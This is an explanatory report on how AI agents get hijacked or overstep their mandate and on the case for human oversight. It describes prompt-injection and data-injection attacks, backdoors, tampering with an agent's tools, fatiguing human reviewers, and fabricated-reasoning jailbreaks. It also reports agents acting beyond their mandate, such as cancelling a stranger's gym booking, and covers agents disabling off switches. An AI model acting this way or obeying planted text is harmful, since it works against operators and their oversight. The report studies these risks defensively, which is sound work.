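# Hacked and autonomous AI systems: the risk and the case for human oversight

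## What it means for an AI system to be hacked, to act on its own and to be overseen

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line, an email account or a payment account. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent built on the same model can find a flight, fill in the form and pay for the ticket, often while nobody watches. Tuquero (2026) explains this difference for general readers in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines an agent simply as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and has the right to instruct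 it.

A system that can act can do damage in two different ways. One is hijacking, in which an outsider makes the system serve the outsider's ends against its operator's. The other is overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what its operator asked for or allowed, with no outsider involved. The usual proposal for both is human oversight, which some writers call human moderation. It consists of arrangements by which people approve, watch, correct or stop what an AI system does. How much oversight can achieve depends largely on how an agent gets from one step to the next.

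### The working cycle of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. From this, the model produces either a final answer or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. One request from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

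Note that the model itself only ever produces text. The harness does the acting, so there is a gap between the request for an action and the action, and anyone who wants to put a check on an agent, human or automatic, can put it there. Note also that the prompt keeps growing. Codex keeps the old prompt intact at the front of each new one, which means that a sentence that came in with a web page at step 3 is still in front of the model at step 40. (When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and a stray sentence may or may not survive that.)

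### Why instructions and data arrive in the same stream

Before the model reads a prompt, software converts all of it into tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text. The operator's instructions, the user's request and an email from a stranger end up in one sequence. OpenAI's system labels each item with a role and ranks the roles by priority, with the system's own instructions at the top. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) states the intended rule that system and user messages supply trusted instructions, while anything from outside is data for the model to process and never obey. But the model has only learned to give weight to these labels, and no mechanism enforces them.

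In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the entry in a form that the database can treat only as data. A language model offers no such form, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws a similar comparison with computers that mark parts of their memory as off limits for running code, and finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

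Developers can make prompt injection attacks less likely to succeed. The recipe behind *Meta-SecAlign* trains a model to prefer the answer to the genuine request over the answer to a simulated attack. David C thinks it quite possible that such methods will never stop these attacks completely, and OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

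*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data could still mislead an agent even if models learned to ignore every instruction from outside. Jeong and Xing (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested this with attacks that contain no instructions. They disguised malicious data as data the agent trusts, such as a resource's identifier or the record of where a message came from, and the attacks worked on off-the-shelf models and on complete agents. For example, a forged label could make a stranger's invoice look like the regular supplier's, and the agent would pay the wrong account while following its operator's instructions exactly.

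### Routes of compromise

Of these routes, prompt injection depends most directly on this mixing. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, and the system follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system they never had access to. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues first described in 2023. Krebs on Security (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist talks people out of their precautions, except that here a machine is persuading another machine.

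Other attacks target what the model has learned or stored. Poisoned training data can degrade a model's decisions in general or plant a backdoor, a harmful response that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Someone with direct access to the model can also plant a backdoor. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that computer scientists planted one in an AI model that directs robots, so that a secret code word set off dangerous behaviour. The same team built a defence that looks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out, according to Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*.

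An agent's memory is easier to attack than its training, since many agents keep notes from one session to the next. A forged email might lead an assistant to record that the company's accountant has a new address. The assistant could then send invoices there for months after someone deletes the email. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the source of that premise is gone.

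An attacker who tampers with an AI system's tools does not need to deceive the model. In 2025 someone published postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email. It used the name of Postmark, an established email company that had nothing to do with it. The package gained users' trust over 15 versions. Users then installed what looked like a routine update, version 1.0.16, which secretly copied their emails to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) traced the theft to a single added line of code.

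Agents also carry keys, which work like passwords and prove an agent's identity to other services. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes an unprotected database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database held a key for every registered agent, and anyone with a key could post and send messages as that agent. Fortune (2026) reported that 1.5 million keys were exposed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone exploited the data before it came down, so as far as is known, the keys were exposed but not stolen.

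Finally, an attacker can bypass the AI model and take over the machine it controls. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy hacked a humanoid robot made by Unitree. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed at the outlet's reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao said the method was to enter the robot's system remotely and then activate the motors directly. The robot's AI model plays no part in such an attack, so even a well-behaved model has no chance to refuse.

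### Three things that "independent" can mean

People who worry about AI systems making independent decisions may have any of three situations in mind, and the word hides the differences.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Operators grant it deliberately, because an agent that stops to ask about everything saves little work. Its presence therefore doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends raising autonomy in stages as operators gain experience with a system.

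An AI system that is following an attacker's instructions can look to its operator as if it is acting on its own, because in both cases the system has stopped doing what it should and is doing something else.

In the remaining sense, an AI system pursues a task by means that nobody authorised. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. No hacker had compromised the assistant, and its user had wanted only to move up the waitlist. The intrusion of OpenAI's test agents into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is a far more serious case of the same kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Tuquero interviewed, compares such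 agents to a chess program that beats its human opponent. He says that it is a program pursuing its objectives and that consciousness is irrelevant.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, makes the same division. It lists attacks on models and models with backdoors separately from "uncompromised models" that cause harm anyway, for example by meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's running time and turns off security updates because they require restarts.

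So a hijacked system need not be independent. Qu's robot had no latitude whatever, and a model that only scores CVs takes no action of its own. Nor does an independent system need a hacker, as the stranger on the gym waitlist found out. The worst case is the combination, where an attacker supplies the goal and the agent's own capacity for planning supplies the means. There is already some evidence that this is practical: OpenAI trained an AI model to write injections against its own browser agent, and the resulting attacks steered the agent through harmful tasks that ran to tens and sometimes hundreds of steps. (Criminals who run their own agents against other people are a separate problem. Those agents do what their operators want.)

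### One email assistant, with and without a person watching

A user about to go on holiday might ask an assistant with access to their inbox and calendar to set up an out-of-office reply. Normally, the assistant reads the calendar for the dates, skims recent mail, writes the reply, switches it on and reports back. This takes perhaps five turns of the cycle, and the user makes no decisions along the way.

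OpenAI demonstrated the hijacked version of this task. The company's attack-finding model placed an email in the user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for the out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as authoritative and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

In an example of overreach, there is no planted email, and the user also asks the assistant to keep that week free of meetings. The assistant finds a planning session with eleven colleagues on the Tuesday. It could decline on the user's behalf, but its calendar access also lets it delete the session for everyone, and it does so because that leaves the week free. This example is invented, but it follows the same pattern as the gym booking.

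With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. The person normally responds to an approval prompt, an on-screen request to allow or refuse the agent's next action. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. Here the prompt would show a letter of resignation addressed to the chief executive, and any user who read it would refuse. Deleting the meeting would trigger a prompt only if somebody had put calendar deletions on the list of actions that need approval. The five countries' guidance recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, draw up that list and concentrate on actions that are costly or hard to reverse, so calendar deletions might well be left off.

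With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. OpenAI's Watch Mode comes close to this. A watcher would see the assistant start a message to the chief executive when it should have been in the settings for automatic replies, and could halt it. This would be an override, in which a person stops or reverses a system's action. The watcher might have only seconds, and the directorate cautions that agents can outpace human monitoring. A watcher who acts too late can still put the meeting back in the calendar with an apology, but the letter will already have arrived.

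Some attacks get past both arrangements. If the assistant had sent its mail through the fake postmark-mcp package, the user could have read and approved a harmless message, and the package would still have sent a copy to the thief. An approval prompt shows what the model has asked a tool to do, which may differ from what the tool does. An attacker with a stolen key may never trigger the prompt.

Besides relying on human oversight, operators can limit what a system is able to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, data theft becomes much more likely when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three, and its operator can remove one, for instance by allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses. David C favours fixed limits of this kind, which apply whether or not anyone is paying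 attention.

### The three premises

The case for requiring human oversight of AI agents rests on three premises, and different evidence bears on each.

The hijacking premise is that outsiders can make AI systems act against their operators. Controlled attacks can establish that this is possible, but real incidents are needed to show that attackers try this and succeed against systems in ordinary use.

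The autonomy premise is that a failure, whether or not it began with a hacker, is harder to stop when the system acts without a person deciding each step. This is a comparison, so a list of alarming incidents alone cannot prove it. The relevant evidence is how far each failure went before anyone noticed, and whether requiring a person's decision would have stopped it sooner.

The oversight premise, that human oversight reduces the harm, depends on the most conditions. A person has to see the action that matters, understand it and respond in time, and the result has to be better than what fixed limits would have achieved without anyone watching. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether approval steps that users click through passively create only an illusion of oversight. If they do, an approval prompt would not protect anyone, even if the hijacking and autonomy premises were both true.

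## The theoretical case for a human check

The autonomy premise concerns the size of failures more than their frequency. Scharre (2016) makes a careful argument for it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. He compares weapons that choose their own targets with weapons that wait for a person's approval. He allows that autonomous weapons may fail less often, but he worries about what he calls damage potential, the amount of damage a failing system can do before a person corrects it.

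He illustrates this with four weapons for attacking radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar that it finds for itself. The other two are imagined drones that each carry several missiles. One radios a person for approval before each shot, and the other fires without approval. Suppose all four use the same sensor and targeting software, and the software starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit only something that happens to be in front of it, and its operator can decline to launch another. The Harpy has hours to find a wrong target but can hit only one. The operator of the drone that needs approval might approve one bad shot before noticing the problem, but the other drone can keep firing until it runs out of missiles.

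The problem grows with the number of copies. A flaw or an opening for hackers in one system is likely to be present in every identical system, so a whole fleet running the same software could make the same mistake. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same one in the same way.

Scharre gives no formula, but for AI agents his argument comes to roughly this:

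harm = copies × actions per hour × harm per action × hours until stopped

In an invented example, a single tool that takes 10 actions an hour goes wrong for an hour before somebody stops it, so it takes 10 bad actions. If 500 agents share a flaw, take 60 actions an hour each and run for a day before anyone stops them, they take 720,000 bad actions. That is 72,000 times as many as in the first failure, although each bad action may be no worse.

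This simplification assumes that every action during the failure is bad and that the harms add up. A hijacked agent might instead do a day of ordinary work and make one fraudulent transfer, in which case the total harm depends almost entirely on the harm per action. If that action is irreversible, stopping the agent quickly afterwards achieves very little, so the check has to come before the action.

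A person can reduce two of the factors in the formula. A human on the loop shortens the time until the system stops. A human in the loop limits bad actions to those the person lets through, but this requires many people. The 500 agents in the example would produce 30,000 requests an hour, and at ten seconds per request, answering them would take more than 80 people working without a break. Fixed limits reduce the other factors without anyone watching, since a spending cap lowers the harm per action and a rate limit lowers the actions per hour. The formula therefore supports the autonomy premise fairly directly but the oversight premise only partially, because human oversight is one of several ways to make the product smaller.

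Scharre claims only that a person limits failures, and his main example includes mistakes by the human operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. A system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the machine's identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. Nine days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet after the operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that doing so would make it fire in its current mode.

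Even so, Scharre argues that the operators prevented something worse, because they could halt the system once they knew it was misbehaving. It is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise, but an incident the day after the Tornado's loss gives his claim some support. Another Patriot locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar, which suggests that a similar loss could have happened again.

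### Why a system might leave the decision to a person

In Scharre's account, a person outside the machine catches the failure. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off switch working. A machine can't achieve its goal while it is off, so disabling the switch could be a useful step towards almost any goal, even if nobody gave the machine an instinct for self-preservation.

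In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once and produce U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's objective is to do well by the human, but it has only probabilities for U. (An "incentive" here is just a difference in expected value between choices. The robot doesn't need to want anything.)

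If the robot decides alone, its best policy is to act when the average value E[U] is positive and to switch itself off otherwise. That gives it max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and the human knows U and chooses sensibly, then good actions go ahead and bad ones count as zero, which gives E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least E[U] and at least 0, and so

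E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 8, because the reviewer lets the good actions through and stops the bad ones. The gain of 6 is the expected loss that the reviewer prevents.

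Real reviewers miss some bad actions. If a reviewer misses a share m of them, waiting is worth 8 − 6m, and the gain over acting at once falls to 6(1 − m). For a reviewer who misses half, the gain is 3, so the review is a net loss if the time and delay it involves reduce the value by more than 3.

Reviewers also block good actions. If this one blocks a share f of them, the gain becomes 6(1 − m) − 8f. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has m = f = 0.5, and the gain is −1, so the system does better without the reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that if the switch goes off at random, waiting is never better than the best of the robot's other choices. For waiting to help, the human's decision has to carry information about U. They argue, for example, that it would be irresponsible to fit a self-driving car with a big red button for an unaccompanied toddler on the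 way to preschool.

They also derive a version of the result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The left-hand product grows when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The right-hand product is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's interventions were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and allows any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

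A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have handled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its usefulness drops as a result, and drops faster when it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make their systems as unsure as possible. They also point out a gap in their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself.

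The game is an idealised account of why today's agents defer. An agent built on a language model usually asks for approval because its harness forces it to or because its training makes asking likely, and it need not calculate E[U] to do so. But the same arithmetic applies to an operator deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, whatever goes on inside the agent.

### What hijacking does to the argument

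The robot's reason to wait comes entirely from its uncertainty about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only when the human never makes a mistake. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who sends the machine messages about what they want, and also find that a machine that refrains from disabling its off switch must be uncertain about the human's preferences.

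An attacker can remove the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the action in the example is a payment, and a planted email convinces the agent that the payment is certainly fine. The agent now gives U = +10 a probability of 1. It expects 10 from acting but only 8 from waiting for a reviewer who refuses one payment in five, so it expects to lose 2 by asking, even though the real odds are no better than before. If the attacker replaces the agent's goal, a competent reviewer is only an obstacle to the agent, because the reviewer would refuse every action that serves the new goal.

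For the operator, by contrast, a hijacking makes bad actions more likely, so a reviewer who can still recognise them becomes more valuable. The hijacked agent has lost its reason to ask for review just when the operator most needs it to, so the check cannot depend on the agent's willingness to ask.

An ordinary programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies machines that learn what a human values from the human's instructions, and gives them a 10% chance of a sign error in their reward function that their models do not account for. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the machine causes a loss of 50 whatever the human orders. The average loss across all cases is therefore 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at most. A shutdown instruction does not help if the machine treats it as evidence to weigh against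 its other beliefs, because the faulty machine weighs it and carries on.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The human could now order a cautious action, worth 1, followed by a shutdown. This earned 1 when the machine worked and 0 when it was faulty, or 0.9 on average. That result supports a hard override, but when Carey gave the faulty machine a path that avoided the place where the shutdown command worked, it took the path and the losses returned. He concludes that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown as long as one small, verified module works, instead of systems that obey only if their whole picture of human values is right. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that the stop signal should come from an event the agent cannot manipulate.

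Some machines of this kind have been proven to obey a shutdown, but the proofs assume conditions that attackers can break. *Human Control* (2023) lists four, including that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. An attacker breaks the latter condition by showing the agent a forged invoice while the human looks at the genuine one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes an approach that does not rely on uncertainty. Its agent has five separate objectives, with deference to the human weighted highest and the task lowest, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned each objective slightly wrong. But this holds for the agent as designed. For an agent that an attacker has modified, he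 proves that no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop accepting correction. The proof uses the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish. A verdict on a particular hacked agent may still be possible, but an operator would be unwise to count on getting one. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible over a limited number of steps, which is some reason to keep runs between checks short.

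A human check can be more or less outside the system. An approval step in the harness is outside the model, so a planted email that deceives the model does not remove it. But the step still runs on the computer, so an attacker who controls the computer can remove it, just as Darknavy's hackers shut out the Unitree robot's controller. Scharre saw this problem in weapons supervised remotely, where one hack could both cause the wrong attacks and block the command to stop them. The supervised defensive weapons in use when he wrote had crews on site, with wired connections and physical access, who could disable the weapons by hand.

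Cutting the communication link to keep hackers out makes a break-in somewhat less likely, but it could make the harm from one much greater, because the operators can no longer take back control. Scharre calls this a strange choice for autonomous weapons. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick.

### Stopping a system that is still learning

A working stop switch can cause a problem if the system learns from experience, because it may learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains the human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If interrupted trips earn nothing, going outside for a box earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so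 the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. By the same process, a robot could learn to avoid its supervisor or disable the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. During an interruption, the robot follows a substitute policy, such as standing still, and should keep learning as though it would never be interrupted again. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own choices become as good as those of an agent that nobody interrupts.

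Whether a system has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. The best next action is the same whether or not somebody is about to press the button, so interruptions do not distort the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If the button forces that action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the actions that led to it, and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by changing Sarsa slightly so that, after an interruption, it learns from the action the agent would have chosen itself.

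The proofs need strong assumptions. The designers must have specified the reward correctly. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the world must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The chance that pressing the button works must also start below certainty and rise to it only in the long run, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that limiting interruptions lets the agent still converge on the best behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic world, but no one could build that agent.

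They left open whether methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly could be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy gradient, a leading method of this type, is not safely interruptible as it stands, though a simple modification can sometimes make it so. Developers commonly use policy gradient methods to train language models. If an agent's model no longer changes once it is in use, being stopped then can't teach it to avoid the button, but it could have learned to do so in training.

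Safe interruptibility is therefore worth having, and it removes one objection to human overrides, that using them teaches the system to resist. It does not protect against an attacker who disables the button or affect whether the person presses it at the right time.

### When asking more often makes things worse

The off-switch game has one decision and one reviewer, who never tires. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps, and at each one the AI either acts or asks. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the miss rate m is no longer constant.

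Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. An automatic guard gives each action of a coding agent a risk score, lets the low scores through and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For a reviewer who has handled ℓ requests:

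reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer falls to 60% at the 45th request and reaches the floor at the 65th. Turan ran the model on 125 actions he had labelled by hand, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and varied how many the guard sent for review.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
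|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about every action is worse than asking about fewer. If the guard sends the reviewer too few requests, it lets dangerous actions through on its own. If it sends too many, the reviewer is exhausted by the time the dangerous ones arrive. Suppose that 20 dangerous actions are still to come while the reviewer's reliability is falling, and that one extra request now lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points. On average, the reviewer will then miss 0.4 more dangerous actions. The extra request is worth making only if the chance that it is dangerous and the reviewer catches it is above 40%. For a routine command to list some files, that chance is far lower.

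An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When Turan's guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed every time until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, after which its chances of success rose too. A more selective guard delays the attack, but an attacker who keeps adding harmless actions can still tire the reviewer.

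Turan acknowledges that his result, a limit on useful oversight, follows from his assumption that the reviewer tires. No human took part in the study, the shape of the decline is assumed, and the formula doesn't let the reviewer recover with rest. On the other hand, his fresh reviewer is perfect, which no real one is. The high failure rates in the table come partly from testing a weak guard on a hard set of actions, so they are not reliable estimates for real products. It is also somewhat unclear what the guard should catch. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous.

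I think the qualitative point still holds, because it depends only on attention being limited and the guard being better than chance at picking what to send.

Fifty agents under one reviewer would reach the limit far sooner than one agent. More reviewers or longer breaks would delay reaching it.

### Rogue AI, by accident and on purpose

This report has so far assumed an operator who wants the system to behave. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, drops that assumption in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it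 could copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any person. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals autonomously, and that it would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

He then describes several ways this could happen. The simplest is that someone does it deliberately. Once the recipe is available and the hardware is cheap enough, it would take only one or a few people who want mass death, perhaps out of hatred or in a psychotic episode. It could also happen without ill will. A system may adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal, as when a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks comes to treat people as obstacles. It may also find a way to reward itself and then put continuing that reward above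 everything else. Competition between companies and between armies adds to the danger because it favours more autonomous systems, which are the dangerous designs.

When Bengio wrote, he could still say that language models had little or no agency. Agents with email and payment accounts are now ordinary products, which makes his argument more pressing.

The strongest objection is that Bengio shows such a system could exist but gives no reason to think it probable. He raises this objection himself against two of his claims. He replies that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, that a slight misalignment could have large effects if the system is much more powerful than people, and that there are several routes to the same disaster. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't establish a probability, and without one it is hard to decide how much to give up for protection.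 The objection is much weaker against the modest conclusion that powerful systems should not act unchecked while the probability is unknown.

Human approval does not protect against a person who deliberately builds a rogue AI, because that person is its operator, and every approval prompt would go to someone who wants the harm. Bengio's proposals therefore go well beyond supervision. They include a ban on giving autonomy to powerful systems, international treaties, and efforts to reduce the misery and injustice that he thinks feed violence.

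### The values that theory leaves open

These models show how certain quantities combine, but not what their values are. In the payment example, let q be the share of actions that are bad and m the share of bad actions the reviewer misses. Before subtracting the cost of review, the gain over letting the agent act is 30q(1 − m). If a review costs 0.3 and the reviewer misses half of the bad actions, review is worthwhile when more than 1 action in 50 is bad. If the reviewer misses nine in ten, it is worthwhile only when more than 1 in 10 is bad. Whether a policy is sensible or wasteful can therefore depend on m, which can be measured only through experiments on real supervisors and records of real approvals. The same is true of the point at which reviewers tire and the hours that pass before anyone notices a failure.

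The probability of rare failures is especially hard to estimate. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. Testing helps, but its results can be falsely reassuring. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of firing on a friendly aircraft would do so about 200 times over two million encounters.

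Hijacking adds a further complication because q can change with attackers' behavior. Attackers raise it when they find a method that works or a target worth the effort, so an operator who measures q in a month with few attacks may learn little about its value the next month.

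## Controlled attacks on AI agents

Researchers can test how an agent responds to an attack by giving it an ordinary task, planting a hidden instruction in something it will read, and counting how often it follows that instruction. Greshake and colleagues published a paper on this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, in 2023. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration in which an email invitation let attackers locate a target, steal data and turn on a boiler.

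AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, made such experiments easy to repeat. It is a public set of everyday agent tasks, in four groups, into which researchers can insert attacks. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. An agent that refuses to do anything would get the best possible score, zero, so researchers also count how many of the user's tasks the agent finishes, both with and without an attack.

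How often attacks succeed depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attacks, which someone writes once and plants, from adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker watches what the agent does, rewrites the text and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times on one task. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers and adaptive methods succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A good score on a static test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against an adaptive attacker.

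### Why models mistake data for commands

A model could resist a planted command by registering that the text came from a web page and is therefore only data, which would work however the command was worded. Or it could recognise the text as a familiar kind of attack, which works only if the attack resembles the training examples. Ye and colleagues investigated which of these defences today's models rely on.

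Researchers built small classifiers, called role probes, that use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each token) to estimate which role the model has assigned to the token. To train the probes, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five role labels in turn, such as "user" or "tool". Because the text was the same under every label, the probes could learn only from the differences in activations that the labels caused.

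The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, in which the model had written out its reasoning before each answer. With correct labels, the reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with no labels and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The labels made almost no difference because the model was identifying the text by its style. Similarly, in 200 real conversations tested on four models, text that users had written still registered as user text, at 76% to 88%, after the researchers relabelled it as the output of a tool. A command hidden in a web page reaches an agent in the same way, as text that sounds like a user's but is labelled as tool output.

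To test whether this confusion leads to hijacking, Ye and colleagues put one file-leaking command in 212 different wrappings, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts on an agent summarising web pages, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

Another of their attacks exploits the reasoning that many models produce before they act. A model normally acts on its own conclusions without checking where they came from, so the researchers planted fabricated reasoning in the model's usual style. The target was an agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injections worked at most 2% of the time, except on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%.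 Fabricated reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

The method also worked in plain chat, on 313 harmful requests that the models otherwise almost always refused. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model changed the style of the fabricated reasoning and kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

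The rephrasing experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because it changes the style but keeps the argument the same. Rewriting might weaken a text in other ways too, but the probe readings fell along with the success rate, as expected if style is the cause. The probes covered only four models, none among the largest, so the biggest commercial models may keep better track of sources. If they don't, then developers who train a model on known attacks are mostly teaching it to recognise those attacks, and it will keep failing on new ones.

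### Hijackings that leave the user's task intact

Users tend to notice when an attack makes an agent drop their task, because the task doesn't get done. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a less noticeable attack on browser agents, which move from page to page with their user's logins and permissions. The attack spreads its instructions over several pages along the agent's route. Each instruction asks for a small step that looks like part of the task, and the last sends the agent back to finish what the user asked for.

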